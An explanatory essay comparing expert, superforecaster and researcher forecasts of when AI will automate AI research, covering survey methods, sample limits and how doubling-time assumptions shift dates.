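Forecasters can also weigh evidence that no model includes, such as politics or the history of earlier technologies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the group behind the median of 2050. Its experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute compares them with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions about world events. Their record shows skill at questions that resolve within a few years, but it is less clear how well they can forecast decades ahead.

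The superforecasters' median for AGI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. The institute also asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster said 2028, and members of the public said 2037. The superforecasters' earlier forecast is unusual, since *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, also from the institute, found that experts tend to predict more progress when the two groups disagree.

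The wording of such questions affects the answers. In one case, panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. A prediction that 25% will choose "rapid" may mean that there is a 25% chance of clearly rapid progress, or that a quarter of the panel will call almost any outcome rapid. The AGI forecast likewise depends on what the panel will agree to call AGI.

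METR (2025) asked more directly about AI research in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, published in August 2025. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated how likely automated research was to make AI progress three times as fast by 2029. The specialists gave 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Both groups also said how hypothetical results from tests of AI systems would change their forecasts.

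With so few participants, one or two different people could have changed either number noticeably. The specialists may also have chosen their field because they already expected rapid progress. An intelligence explosion usually implies more than a tripling of the pace, since five years of progress would still take 20 months. Even so, 8% now looks low, because METR's November 2026 range for the speed-up at Anthropic already reached threefold, though not all of that speed-up came from AI.

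### What AI researchers think

Field and colleagues conducted long interviews to learn why researchers disagree. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers found some of them through papers and conference workshops on self-improving AI, and the rest through personal contacts and recommendations.

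Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered 14 questions about how AI would speed up AI research, whether the gains would lead to further gains, which milestones would show that this had begun, whether companies would release the resulting systems, and what risks and remedies the researchers saw. The interviewers did not ask for dates or probabilities, so the study is more informative about the reasons behind forecasts than about the forecasts themselves.

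Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 doubted, for technical reasons, that growth would be explosive. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce an idea that changes the whole field, because even experts can't reliably recognise one in advance. But the same student expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within a year or two, so a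 forecaster can doubt an explosion and still expect useful automation soon.

Each side has an explanation for the other's view. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. An academic said that his profession rewards criticism, and another participant said that raising the subject in academia could make you look like "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress. Several people also noted that firm believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which may explain part of the difference.

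The study can't show what AI researchers in general believe, because most of those invited declined and many of those who took part already worked on the subject. The definition of an intelligence explosion that participants heard required only exponential growth that eventually sustains itself, so someone could expect one without expecting the growth rate to rise. One author devised the categories alone, and an AI model sorted participants into some of them. The counts are also inconsistent. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use, but according to the results section, half of the 20 who gave a clear view expected this.

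### Why the dates differ so much

Forecasters who agree on the event and the starting point can still get very different dates if they disagree about the feedback. Suppose the time horizon starts at 16 hours in spring 2026 and the next doubling takes four months. Ten doublings would raise it to about eight years of human work.

- If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, because AI speeds up its own development, all ten take about 26 months and end in mid-2028.
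- If every doubling takes four months, they end in mid-2029.
- If each takes 25% longer than the last, because ideas get harder to find or computing power runs short, they take 11 years and end in 2037.

The second doubling takes 3.6, 4 or 5 months, a difference too small for METR's tests to detect at this length.

Expectations about computing power also differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, or growth of about 17% a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year. The two numbers measure different things, because large data centres also do work unrelated to AI and newer chips do more with the same power. But forecasters who expect construction to limit the supply of chips have reason to expect the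 trend in capability to slow too.

Forecasters still disagree about when the last tasks will be automated. If AI's ability to choose good research questions improves along with its other abilities, full automation should follow soon after AI can complete months-long projects, but if that ability requires a conceptual breakthrough, trends can't be used to predict when it will arrive. Cunningham and colleagues add that politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of systems that are technically ready, and a forecast based only on capability leaves this out.

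So far, recent test results favour the earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute says they suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to move forecasts of benchmark scores and long software tasks earlier, but a weaker reason to move forecasts of full automation, because benchmarks mostly leave out the work that sceptics expect to be hardest to automate.
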